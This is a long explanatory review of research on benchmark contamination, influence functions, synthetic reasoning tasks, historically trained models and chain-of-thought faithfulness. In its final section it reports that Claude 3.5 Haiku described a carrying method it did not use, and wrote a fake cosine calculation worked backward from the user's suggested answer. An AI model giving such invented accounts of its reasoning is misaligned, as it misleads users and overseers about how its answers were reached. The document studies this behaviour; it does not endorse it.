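The simplest method is to search for identical text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the longest stretches of an OLMo model's answer that also occur word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. It ignores matches that run across the end of a sentence or line, and keeps only those whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then shows up to ten documents for each match it keeps. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool searches a sorted index instead of reading the whole corpus.

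In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One step was to count the ways of choosing four things out of ten, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, and the tool found this line in the data from the later stages of training. OLMo could therefore have copied the step, but the calculation is usually written this way, so a model that worked it out would probably have written the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of an answer.

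The tool also misses many sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming a snippet's variables is enough to hide its source, because this breaks the long match into short ones that many files share.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to find solutions that are worded differently. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 if they point in the same direction. The researchers embedded 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from the later stages that produced Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that follows instructions. They compared each test problem with about 350 million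 texts and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether the closest ones were duplicates.

| Test | Content | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of 100% |
| CodeForces | 468 competitive programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 78% |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% |
| MuSR | 250 murder mysteries | No duplicates |

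Olmo's developers had tried to keep test problems out. Like most developers who describe their filters, they looked for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) that a document shares with a test problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found that no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another open family of models, acknowledges that its filter will not find paraphrased or translated test problems. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes adding an embedding search for the tests most prone to leaks and checking the closest matches by hand.

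The copies of ZebraLogic puzzles were in the data for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Olmo's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think that direct training on the test probably caused the rise. But 49.5% of the test puzzles had copies in the data, so if the training run used all the copies, the model still failed at least a third of the puzzles it had practised on. The score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage. The researchers found no duplicates in that stage's data, so they attribute the earlier rise to better logical reasoning in general.

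### How far to trust the counts

The counts depend on Gemini's labels, so the researchers labelled some pairs by hand and had Gemini label each one ten times. For CodeForces, Gemini missed 30% of the cases where the training text posed a more general version of the test problem, but wrongly accepted only 4% of those where the training text covered just part of the problem. The researchers conclude that their figures are too low, both because of Gemini's errors and because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

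That is probably true of the total number of duplicates, but the share of problems with at least one duplicate is more sensitive to false positives. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of pairs and checks 100 pairs per problem will find at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. The hand-labelled sample had only 23 CodeForces pairs of each kind, too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. For MBPP, Gemini accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking 100 pairs per exercise would produce a false duplicate for nearly every exercise. A second round of grading may have removed some of these errors.

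The same search also gave lower figures, which an error rate of a few per cent would hardly change. When the researchers counted only the closest text to each problem, they found duplicates for 90% of MBPP problems and 28% of CodeForces problems. Soft contamination, their term for contamination by semantic duplicates, is therefore common in Olmo 3 even if the headline figure for CodeForces is too high.

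### Training on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether duplicates raise scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were duplicates of half of a test, with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. To make a semantic duplicate of a murder mystery, they kept the clues that determine the culprit and generated a new story around them. They tested the model on the half it had seen, the unseen half, and a control test from a related field. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

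| Test and type of duplicate | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, new story and side clues | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded and reprogrammed | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The result was clearest for the murder mysteries, where training on half of them improved the model's performance on the other half just as much, but hardly at all on the control. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at problems typical of one test without getting better at reasoning in general. Retrieving stored answers can't explain the gain on the unseen half, because the fine-tuning data held no duplicates of those mysteries and the search found none in the rest of Olmo's training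 data. The gain looks more like what Nwadike and colleagues call task contamination, in which a model relies on practice with a type of problem instead of working out a solution.

The other two tests fit the description less well. Reworded logic puzzles barely helped, and a version that also changed the clues' order and subjects lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Olmo had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control test score more than the MBPP score, so the gain was not confined to one test.

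The controls are also weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo scores close to chance on TrueDetective, the control for the murder mysteries, so the test may be too hard to show a modest improvement in reasoning. ARC Challenge, the control for the logic puzzles, consists of school science questions, and someone could get much better at logic puzzles without learning any science. An unchanged score on either control is therefore weak evidence that a model learned nothing general.

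A second experiment used duplicates at a rate the researchers considered natural. They estimated from MBPP that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given exercise. They then fine-tuned three models either on 10,000 ordinary examples or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four semantic duplicates of each of 125 murder mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates scored higher on unseen mysteries than the clean models, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

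This dose is hard to call "natural". MBPP consists of beginners' exercises, which programmers have solved many times on the web. For CodeForces the researchers confirmed an average of only two or three duplicates per problem, and for the murder mysteries they found none. Yet in the experiment, one training example in 20 was a murder mystery. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and two of the three models started within a few points of that. The duplicates may have taught those two models how to approach this kind of story at all. The experiment shows that such a dose can inflate a score, but it doesn't show how much contamination has inflated any published score.

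### Which documents an answer depends on

A search shows what a model could have used. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out what it did use. The direct method would be to delete one document, retrain the model, see how much less probable its answer has become, and repeat this for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

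1. Take a question and the model's answer, and calculate how each weight would have to change to make the answer more probable.
2. Calculate how training on a particular document changes each weight.
3. Compare the two sets of changes. The document gets a high score if training on it moves the weights in the direction that favours the answer, and a negative score if it moves them the other way.
4. In making the comparison, give less importance to weights that the rest of the training data holds firmly in place.

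The score is *a*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*d*, where *a* and *d* are the changes from the first two steps and *H* measures how strongly the training data constrains the weights. For a model with billions of weights, *H* is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere and could read its training corpus, but the corpus isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

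For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope, for example in a JavaScript function that computes (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Documents of this kind were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas the influential documents for most factual questions were different. The sample did contain some of the missing answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents further down the ranking.

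"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" concludes that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval" and relies on procedures learned from many documents. The evidence counts against the idea that the models looked up answers. It counts much less against the idea that they retrieved a template, because a model that stored the slope formula and filled in the numbers would also depend on documents that contain the formula.

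The 5 million documents were only a sample, so it may have missed more influential ones. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that a model would rely on rare documents for such easy sums, but they describe their results as evidence, not proof. They also left out data from later stages of training, where developers now put many worked solutions.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies, including the one above, did not explicitly verify that influence functions find the right documents. To test this, they trained small models with and without the sentences that express a certain fact or grammatical construction, picked cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right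 kind. For facts, the figure was at most 35%, and many of the other sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

A document that contains the answer can therefore matter and still rank low. This weakens the finding that answers to mathematical questions were missing from the top 500, though the gap between factual and mathematical questions remains, since Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. There is also some direct evidence that documents can matter without containing the answer. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they set aside the sentences that matched their filter for it and found the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Retraining without these 60,000 lowered accuracy by a median of 12 points more than retraining without randomly chosen similar sentences. However,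 their models had only about 67 million parameters, and choosing "themselves" over "herself" is a very different task from proving a theorem.

### From open models to closed ones

We can infer more about other corpora from Olmo's corpus than about other models from Olmo's behaviour. Most developers draw on the same public web, so a duplicate of a beginners' exercise found in a 1% sample of Olmo's pretraining data is probably in other large corpora too. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates, because those corpora are larger and because some developers generate paraphrases as training data. But a closed developer may also have a better filter that it hasn't described. Of the nine model reports the researchers checked, only the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a semantic filter, and it gave no details. We can infer little about other developers'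 corpora from the ZebraLogic copies, because they came from data that the Allen Institute put together for one stage of its own training.

It is harder to say how a larger model would use its duplicates. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that, in models of up to 344 million parameters, scores on a mathematics test rose with the number of copies in the pretraining data and with model size. The researchers attribute those gains to memorization rather than generalization. But Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models relied on documents more abstractly related to their answers. A much larger model may well memorize more and also rely more on abstractly related documents.

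These results also don't transfer easily from school exercises to research. To challenge one of Astra's proofs, a critic would have to search for a different theorem with essentially the same proof, rather than a duplicate of the problem.

Publishing training data can also embarrass the developer. Spiesberger and colleagues could find contamination in Olmo only because the Allen Institute had published the model's training data, and they warn readers not to assume that Olmo is more contaminated than other models.

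### How similar is too similar

Even when the whole corpus can be searched, researchers have to decide what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 1,150 of their CodeForces pairs and 1,200 of their MBPP pairs by type. Only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs state the same problem, whether in the same words, in other words or in another language. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems share only the algorithm that solves them.

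One MBPP exercise, for example, gives a string of 0s and 1s and asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of it. The matching training text asks for the largest sum of any stretch in a list of numbers. Replacing every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, and the judge counted the pair as a duplicate. But a model trained on the second problem but not the first still has to find that substitution, which on some views is the reasoning the exercise tests.

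*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) defines contamination differently. It does not count a problem that has the same template as a test problem but different numbers, or one that only uses a related technique. The audit compared 16 open collections of mathematics problems with six tests, and two reviewers sorted pairs of problems without knowing their similarity scores. A filter that removed everything with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 was mostly wrong by this definition, since 52 of the 59 removals that the reviewers checked were distinct problems. Exact matching removed nothing wrongly but found only 7% of the real cases. When a rule added a language model's judgement, about 98% of its removals were correct and it found about 98% of the real cases, so software can apply a definition fairly well once someone has fixed it. The two reviewers did not always agree on how to apply the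 definition, and gave the same label to 89% of the pairs in the main sample.

Under Xin's labels, most of the 63% would probably count as distinct problems, leaving about 420 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs. Xin wants to avoid throwing away useful training data, while Spiesberger and colleagues want to know how well a high score predicts performance on problems unlike those in the corpus.

What should count as a duplicate depends on what a reasoning claim says the model can do. If the claim is that a model can devise an algorithm, any training text that teaches that algorithm counts against it, even if the text applies the algorithm to a very different problem. If the claim is only that the model can recognise which known algorithm fits an unfamiliar problem, a text counts against it only if it also connects the algorithm to that problem. Whoever makes the claim should say which ability they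 mean before anyone searches the corpus. Otherwise a developer could narrow the definition of a duplicate until nothing matches, or a critic could keep widening it.

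## Experiments that choose the training data

Researchers who train a model themselves can decide what counts as new before anyone sees a result. They write a program that generates problems, put some kinds into the training data and keep other kinds for the test. They know everything the model was trained on, so nobody has to search a corpus or rely on a developer's claims about it. But training from scratch is expensive, so the models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones whose reasoning is in dispute.

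### Generated school mathematics

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that generates endless problems in the style of GSM8K, called iGSM. In one problem of this kind, each manatee has 18 ileums (part of the gut), each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ileums, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. The solver has to find that there are 21 manatees with 39 organs each, and to ignore a sentence about walruses. To keep the arithmetic small, all numbers wrap around at 23, as hours do at 12. So 39 becomes 16, and the answer is 14, because 21 × 16 = 336, which wraps around to 14.

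The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on problems that take up to 15 operations. The steps of a 15-operation problem can be arranged in at least 7 billion ways, not counting differences in names and numbers. At 16 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 2 billion bits, so it could not have stored every arrangement. The researchers also reserved about a quarter of the arrangements for testing, so that no test problem shared its arrangement with a training problem.

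The model got 99% of the new problems right. It also solved most problems with 20 to 23 operations, more than in any problem it had trained on, although accuracy fell to about 80% on the hardest. This is clearer evidence that some language model can reason than any available from a commercial model, because a network trained only to predict the next token solved multi-step problems for which its training data contained no ready-made solution.

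Ye and colleagues went further and said that the model plans. Its solutions almost never included a quantity that the question didn't need, and before it wrote the first step, the researchers could tell from its internal state which quantities were needed.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained the same kind of model again and were more sceptical of the results. One of them, Kambhampati, holds that reasoning models perform approximate retrieval. Their model's accuracy fell from 98.8% at 15 operations to 83% at 20 and 58% at 23. Some of the correct answers also came from faulty solutions. In the manatee problem, for example, a solution might use the number of manatees instead of the number of glands and still reach the right answer, because both are 21. The model gave correct answers with valid solutions to only 77% of problems at 20 operations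 and 40% at 23. That is a steep decline, but these problems were still longer than any in its training data.

The evidence for planning weakened more. The training solutions contained no unneeded steps, so the model may have left such steps out only because it was copying those solutions. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions at 15 operations were free of unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on solutions without them. Every training question had also asked about the last quantity in a chain, so the researchers kept the text of some problems and asked about a different quantity. At 20 operations, this raised the share of correct solutions with unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more distractions. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity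 in the original question. Still, at least 90% of the correct solutions left those steps out, so the model did not always work through the whole chain.

Another model trained on solutions that belonged to unrelated problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, while a model that wrote no solution answered 88%. On problems with 15 operations, both got 25% or less. The models could evidently solve short problems without written steps, but not long ones.

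### The "mirage" study

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University, where Kambhampati also works, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from an even simpler task. They used two operations on strings of letters. A shift moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A rotation moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer. They trained the models from scratch, in sizes from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

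The model got everything right on pairs of operations from the training data. When it was trained on shift–shift, shift–rotate and rotate–shift and then tested on rotate–rotate, it got 0.01% right. Even those few correct answers were accidental, because shifting and rotating give the same result for some strings. For example, both turn ANAN into NANA, so the wrong operation produces the right answer. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported score.

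A model trained on four-letter strings also failed on every string of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues concluded that apparent structured reasoning can be a mirage arising from "memorized or interpolated patterns in the training data".

### Why the headlines differ

Both teams tested their models outside the training distribution, but they meant different things by it. In iGSM, a new problem is a longer or differently arranged chain of familiar steps, and the training data contained an enormous variety of chains. In the letter task, the model was trained on three pairs of operations and tested on the fourth. With only three pairs, it could learn each as a single task without separating the two operations. No pair had combined two rotations, so the rule "a rotation goes with a shift" fitted all the training data.

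Some of the letter tests were impossible. In one, the model was trained only on shifts and then tested on rotations. Nothing in its training showed what the word or symbol for rotation means, so we can't learn anything about reasoning from its score of zero. The failure on other lengths depended partly on the training set-up. When the researchers packed the training text so that the model saw a range of lengths, it did better on new ones.

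Zhao and colleagues found that extra training on about 0.015% of the unseen data was generally enough for the model to generalize quickly to the new operations it had failed on. That is about 70 examples, if the percentage is of all four-letter strings. They take this as further evidence that the model depends on having seen similar patterns. But a model that gets hundreds of thousands of strings right after seeing 70 has probably learned a rule, since it is not looking up stored answers, though it needed examples to learn that the rule applied.

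The researchers also support their view with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *B* is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 to 1. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, then *B* = 1. When the two sets have no problem in common, Δ = 1 and the theorem's upper bound on the error rate is above 200%, which rules nothing out. Δ is 1 for the rotate–rotate strings, where the model failed, and also for the reserved iGSM arrangements, where Ye and colleagues' model got 99% right. The theorem guarantees good results when Δ is small and the model has learned its training data well, but it does not imply bad results when Δ is large.

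Model size explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues' largest model trained from scratch had about 24 times as many parameters as the iGSM model, and it failed in the same pattern as the small ones. When they fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on the letter task, Llama 3 8B got 8.5% of the new pairs right and the larger Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. On iGSM, though, the shape of the model mattered. A narrow model with 16 layers solved longer problems than a wide one with four layers and twice as many parameters, so testing only the wide one could have led to a more negative conclusion.

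The Arizona team also gave an example from a commercial model, Google's Gemini, which was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. Gemini correctly identified 1776 as a leap year but then answered that it was a normal year. When The Decoder covered the study in 2025, in *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, its reporter put the question to GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both answered correctly.

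### Turning memorization up and down

Instead of changing the test, Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, changed how hard a model tries to memorize. They trained six versions of each model on the same data, varying only a number α between 0 and 1 in the training objective:

loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss.

The sharpened loss multiplies the differences between the model's scores for candidate tokens by ten before turning them into probabilities. If the correct token scores one point below its only rival, the standard loss gives it a probability of 27% and a penalty of 1.3, while the sharpened loss gives it 0.005% and a penalty of 10. Training with the sharpened loss therefore pushes much harder to put the correct token first.

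For each of five multiple-choice tests, the researchers put 50 questions with their answers into the training data and held out 950. As α increased, accuracy on the 50 seen questions rose for all six models on all five tests, by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of α. Accuracy on the 950 held-out questions barely changed. On one science test, the smallest model's accuracy went from 43.6% to 43.1%.

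Memorization can therefore raise a score without improving the model on questions it hasn't seen. This supports the simple calculation that splits a test score into a seen part and an unseen part, at least when the seen questions are few and varied. The calculation fails for questions as alike as Spiesberger and colleagues' murder mysteries, where training on one half helped just as much on the other half.

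Two details of *Memory Dial* are reasons for caution. The paper reports that larger models respond more strongly to α, but two of the sizes it lists, OPT models with 250 million and 27 billion parameters, are not in the series Meta released. It also cites a shrinking gap between the model's surprise at unseen and at seen text as confirmation of stronger memorization, but one would expect memorization to widen that gap by making seen text less surprising.

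### Models that have read only old text

Generated problems avoid contamination, but they are artificial. Researchers can also control what a model has seen by training it only on text from before a certain date, so that everything later is new to it.

Telling a current model to ignore what it knows about later years works badly, though it would be much cheaper than training one on chosen data. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that GPT-4o kept to the pretended cutoff on 65% of simple factual questions. On questions where a later event affected the answer only indirectly, it did so 51% of the time, and 25% when told to think step by step. Better instructions raised the 51% to 66%, which is still far too low for an experiment that depends on the model not knowing about later events.

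*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) introduces a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI systems to read scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts into old text (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). A third model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and a nominal cutoff of 1900.

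A historical model can also pick up modern knowledge when its developers teach it to hold a conversation. GPT-1900 learned to converse from answers that a modern language model had written. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted only answers whose words all came from a passage in the old corpus or a short list of common words such as "the", but they had a current Claude model write the questions for the first 1,000 answers.

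### Testing for leaks

To test whether these models contain information from after their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They first measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. TypewriterLM, Talkie and GPT-1900 all assigned lower probabilities to events from around their cutoffs onwards, while a modern Llama model showed no such drop.

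They then asked the models to explain the events and give the year. They removed events whose description contained a year and events whose questions Gemini, the judge, could not answer correctly itself, which left 1,744 questions. The strict rule required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the loose rule required only the detail.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, loose |
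|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events are weak evidence that little leaked, because the models recall few events even from the period their training data was meant to cover. TypewriterLM could explain only 6.2% of the events from that period. Its 0.1% for later events comes from one answer out of 1,168, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. If the model recalls leaked events as rarely as legitimate ones, one detected leak suggests about 16 leaked events in the corpus. The true number could well be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than a legitimate one.

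Luo and colleagues traced two other leaks to a likely source. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library's catalogue dates a book by its year of printing but may date a periodical by the year the series began. The filter therefore let in a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which started in 1882, and a later volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789.

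The researchers could find these volumes because they had the corpus, which they have since released. When Talkie came out in April 2026, its developers released the weights but not the training data. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, hoped they would release the data later, since all of it is out of copyright.

### Could such a model make a later discovery?

The most ambitious use of these models is what Luo and colleagues call the Einstein test, which checks whether a model trained only on text written before 1905 can arrive at special relativity. Success would be very strong evidence of reasoning, because the theory did not exist when the training text was written.

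GPT-1900's developer has tried something similar. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model receives evidence about the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot bodies, and radioactive decay, and has to work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain them. The developer trained it on this kind of task through reinforcement learning. This version scored 0.58 on the physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

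This is not a rediscovery of modern physics. The developer acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model's training data "includes some post-1900 data". According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the version underlying the physics models was also trained further on physics texts from before 1905. By then, Max Planck had published his quantum explanation of radiation from hot bodies (1900), and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactivity as one element turning into another (1902). Of the three explanations, only Einstein's 1905 account of the photoelectric effect falls outside that period.

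The score may also be inflated by luck, because the developer chose the training step at which the model scored highest on the evaluation. The choice of evidence in the prompts also gives the model a hint, much as Clever Hans's questioners gave away the answer. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and didn't know which of them would overturn their theories, but whoever wrote the prompts did. The developer has also built a version trained only on filtered pre-1900 text, which addresses the concern about later text in the training data but leaves the hints in the prompts.

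Suppose TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913, explained that gravity bends light because mass curves space, as Einstein proposed in 1915. A single misdated volume containing the idea would be enough to refute the claim that the model worked this out itself. The journal *Nature* started in 1869, so the filter could have let through a volume from 1920, if the library has one, just as it let through *Mineral Resources*. A volume of half a million tokens would make up about a hundred-thousandth of the corpus. The test with historical events would be unlikely to reveal it, because that test has few questions about physics and the model fails most of its questions. Searching the corpus for "Einstein" and "relativity" would be a better check. Anyone can do that with TypewriterLM, but when Talkie was released, only Talkie's developers could search its corpus.

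### From small models to large ones

Successes in small models carry over to larger models better than failures do. If a network with 124 million parameters can learn to combine steps in new ways, training a model to predict the next token does not in itself prevent this. This doesn't show that Astra combined steps in new ways in any particular proof, and Ye and colleagues were careful not to apply their findings directly to models like GPT-4.

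If Talkie never discovers anything, that won't show that language models only retrieve, as critics may claim, because the failure would have too many possible causes. A model as weak as Talkie would probably fail even if larger ones can reason. Even on questions about the past, its own subject, it scored 20% to 23% in *Chronologic* (2026), compared with 98% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 94% for Kimi K3. On a test of common sense, it did about as well as the largest GPT-2 from 2019, which has an eighth as many parameters. Part of its weakness on that test comes from the modern English of the questions, because TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 improved by about four points when Luo and colleagues rewrote them in older prose. Failing to make a discovery also doesn't show an inability to reason, since nearly all the physicists of 1904 failed to discover relativity.

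Developers also can't easily build a historical model as capable as today's best. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are about 4% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, and although libraries can scan more old books, the total supply is fixed.

The developers' model collection, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes a modern twin of Talkie with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. A tester could give both models an invented set of physical laws and a few observations to explain. If both fail, the task is probably too hard for models of this size, and Talkie's failure is not evidence about old text or about reasoning in general. If only Talkie fails, the likely cause is its training text, though not necessarily the text's cutoff date. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Old text also differs in style and subject,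 and scanning adds errors.

Testers can also give generated problems to frontier models. Ye and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2024 and found that it could not solve the harder iGSM problems from a few worked examples. Testing a current model would bear more directly on disputes about current models than another experiment on a model with 124 million parameters. But developers can train on iGSM problems too, so the tester would need to write a new generator and keep it private until the test was over.

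## Written chains of thought and the computation inside the model

Tests on new problems measure how often a model is right, but not how it reaches its answers. One way to find out is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer. Another is to measure or change the computation that produces that text. Reading is much easier, and OpenAI invited people to do it in August when it released what it called the narration of Astra's thinking.

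### Why a valid chain of thought is weak evidence

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how it got there, wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the model's internal computation and found a different method. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. Claude had learned to explain sums from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

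The explanation in that example came after the answer, but a chain written before the answer can also mislead. In another test, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model could not calculate the cosine. It wrote 0.8, and its internal computation showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. On its own, the text looks like a calculation that confirms the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to fit. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root and answered correctly whatever the user suggested.

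A model can also produce a valid chain of thought by reproducing a worked solution from its training data. The final answer may then depend on the written steps, even though the model did not work out any of them. So even a flawless chain is not enough to tell reasoning from retrieval unless there is some other reason to think the steps are new.

### Models that learned from the wrong traces

In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), Kambhampati's group tested how much the content of the text matters by training some models on text that belonged to other problems. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained on mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some learned from examples that gave only the maze and a path through it. Others also saw a trace, which is a log of the squares that a standard search algorithm examined on its way to the path. For a third group, the researchers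 paired each maze with the trace from a different maze.

On new mazes of the same type, the models scored 10% without traces, 79.9% with correct traces and 83.3% with swapped ones. The researchers also trained models on cave-like grids. On a type of cave not in the training data, the model with correct traces solved 62.1% and the one with swapped traces solved 95.4%. A program checked every trace, and none written by the models with swapped traces was valid for its maze.

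Training on correct traces didn't guarantee valid reasoning either. The researchers trained the models further, rewarding them only for correct paths. On familiar caves, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results are evidence against reading the text as a record of how the model found the path, but not against the claim that the model reasons. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible mazes of the first type, so a model that saw 500,000 of them and solves 83% of new ones must be working out the paths in its internal computation rather than looking them up. Writing irrelevant text allows more of this computation, because the model runs through all its layers again for every token. Quanta Magazine mentions a 2024 study in which strings of dots could serve the same purpose.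 Kambhampati's idea that models perform approximate retrieval and the idea that they reason silently both predict that irrelevant words may do little harm.

Using the meaning of their traces would also never have helped the swapped models, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on meaningful text ignores the meaning. Irrelevant text gave Puduppully and colleagues' model little benefit on the longer iGSM problems, so it doesn't always help.

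### Altering a step

If a model reaches its answer through the steps it writes, changing a necessary step should change the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They either changed a number or an arithmetic sign, or inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table shows how often Google's Gemma-2-9B then followed the error to a wrong answer.

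| Task | What the researchers altered | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Number or sign | 3.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | False statement | 6.5% |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | False statement | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | False statement | 40.9% |
| Long sums from BIG-Bench Hard | False statement | 18.6% |
| Long sums from BIG-Bench Hard | Number or sign | 64.5% |

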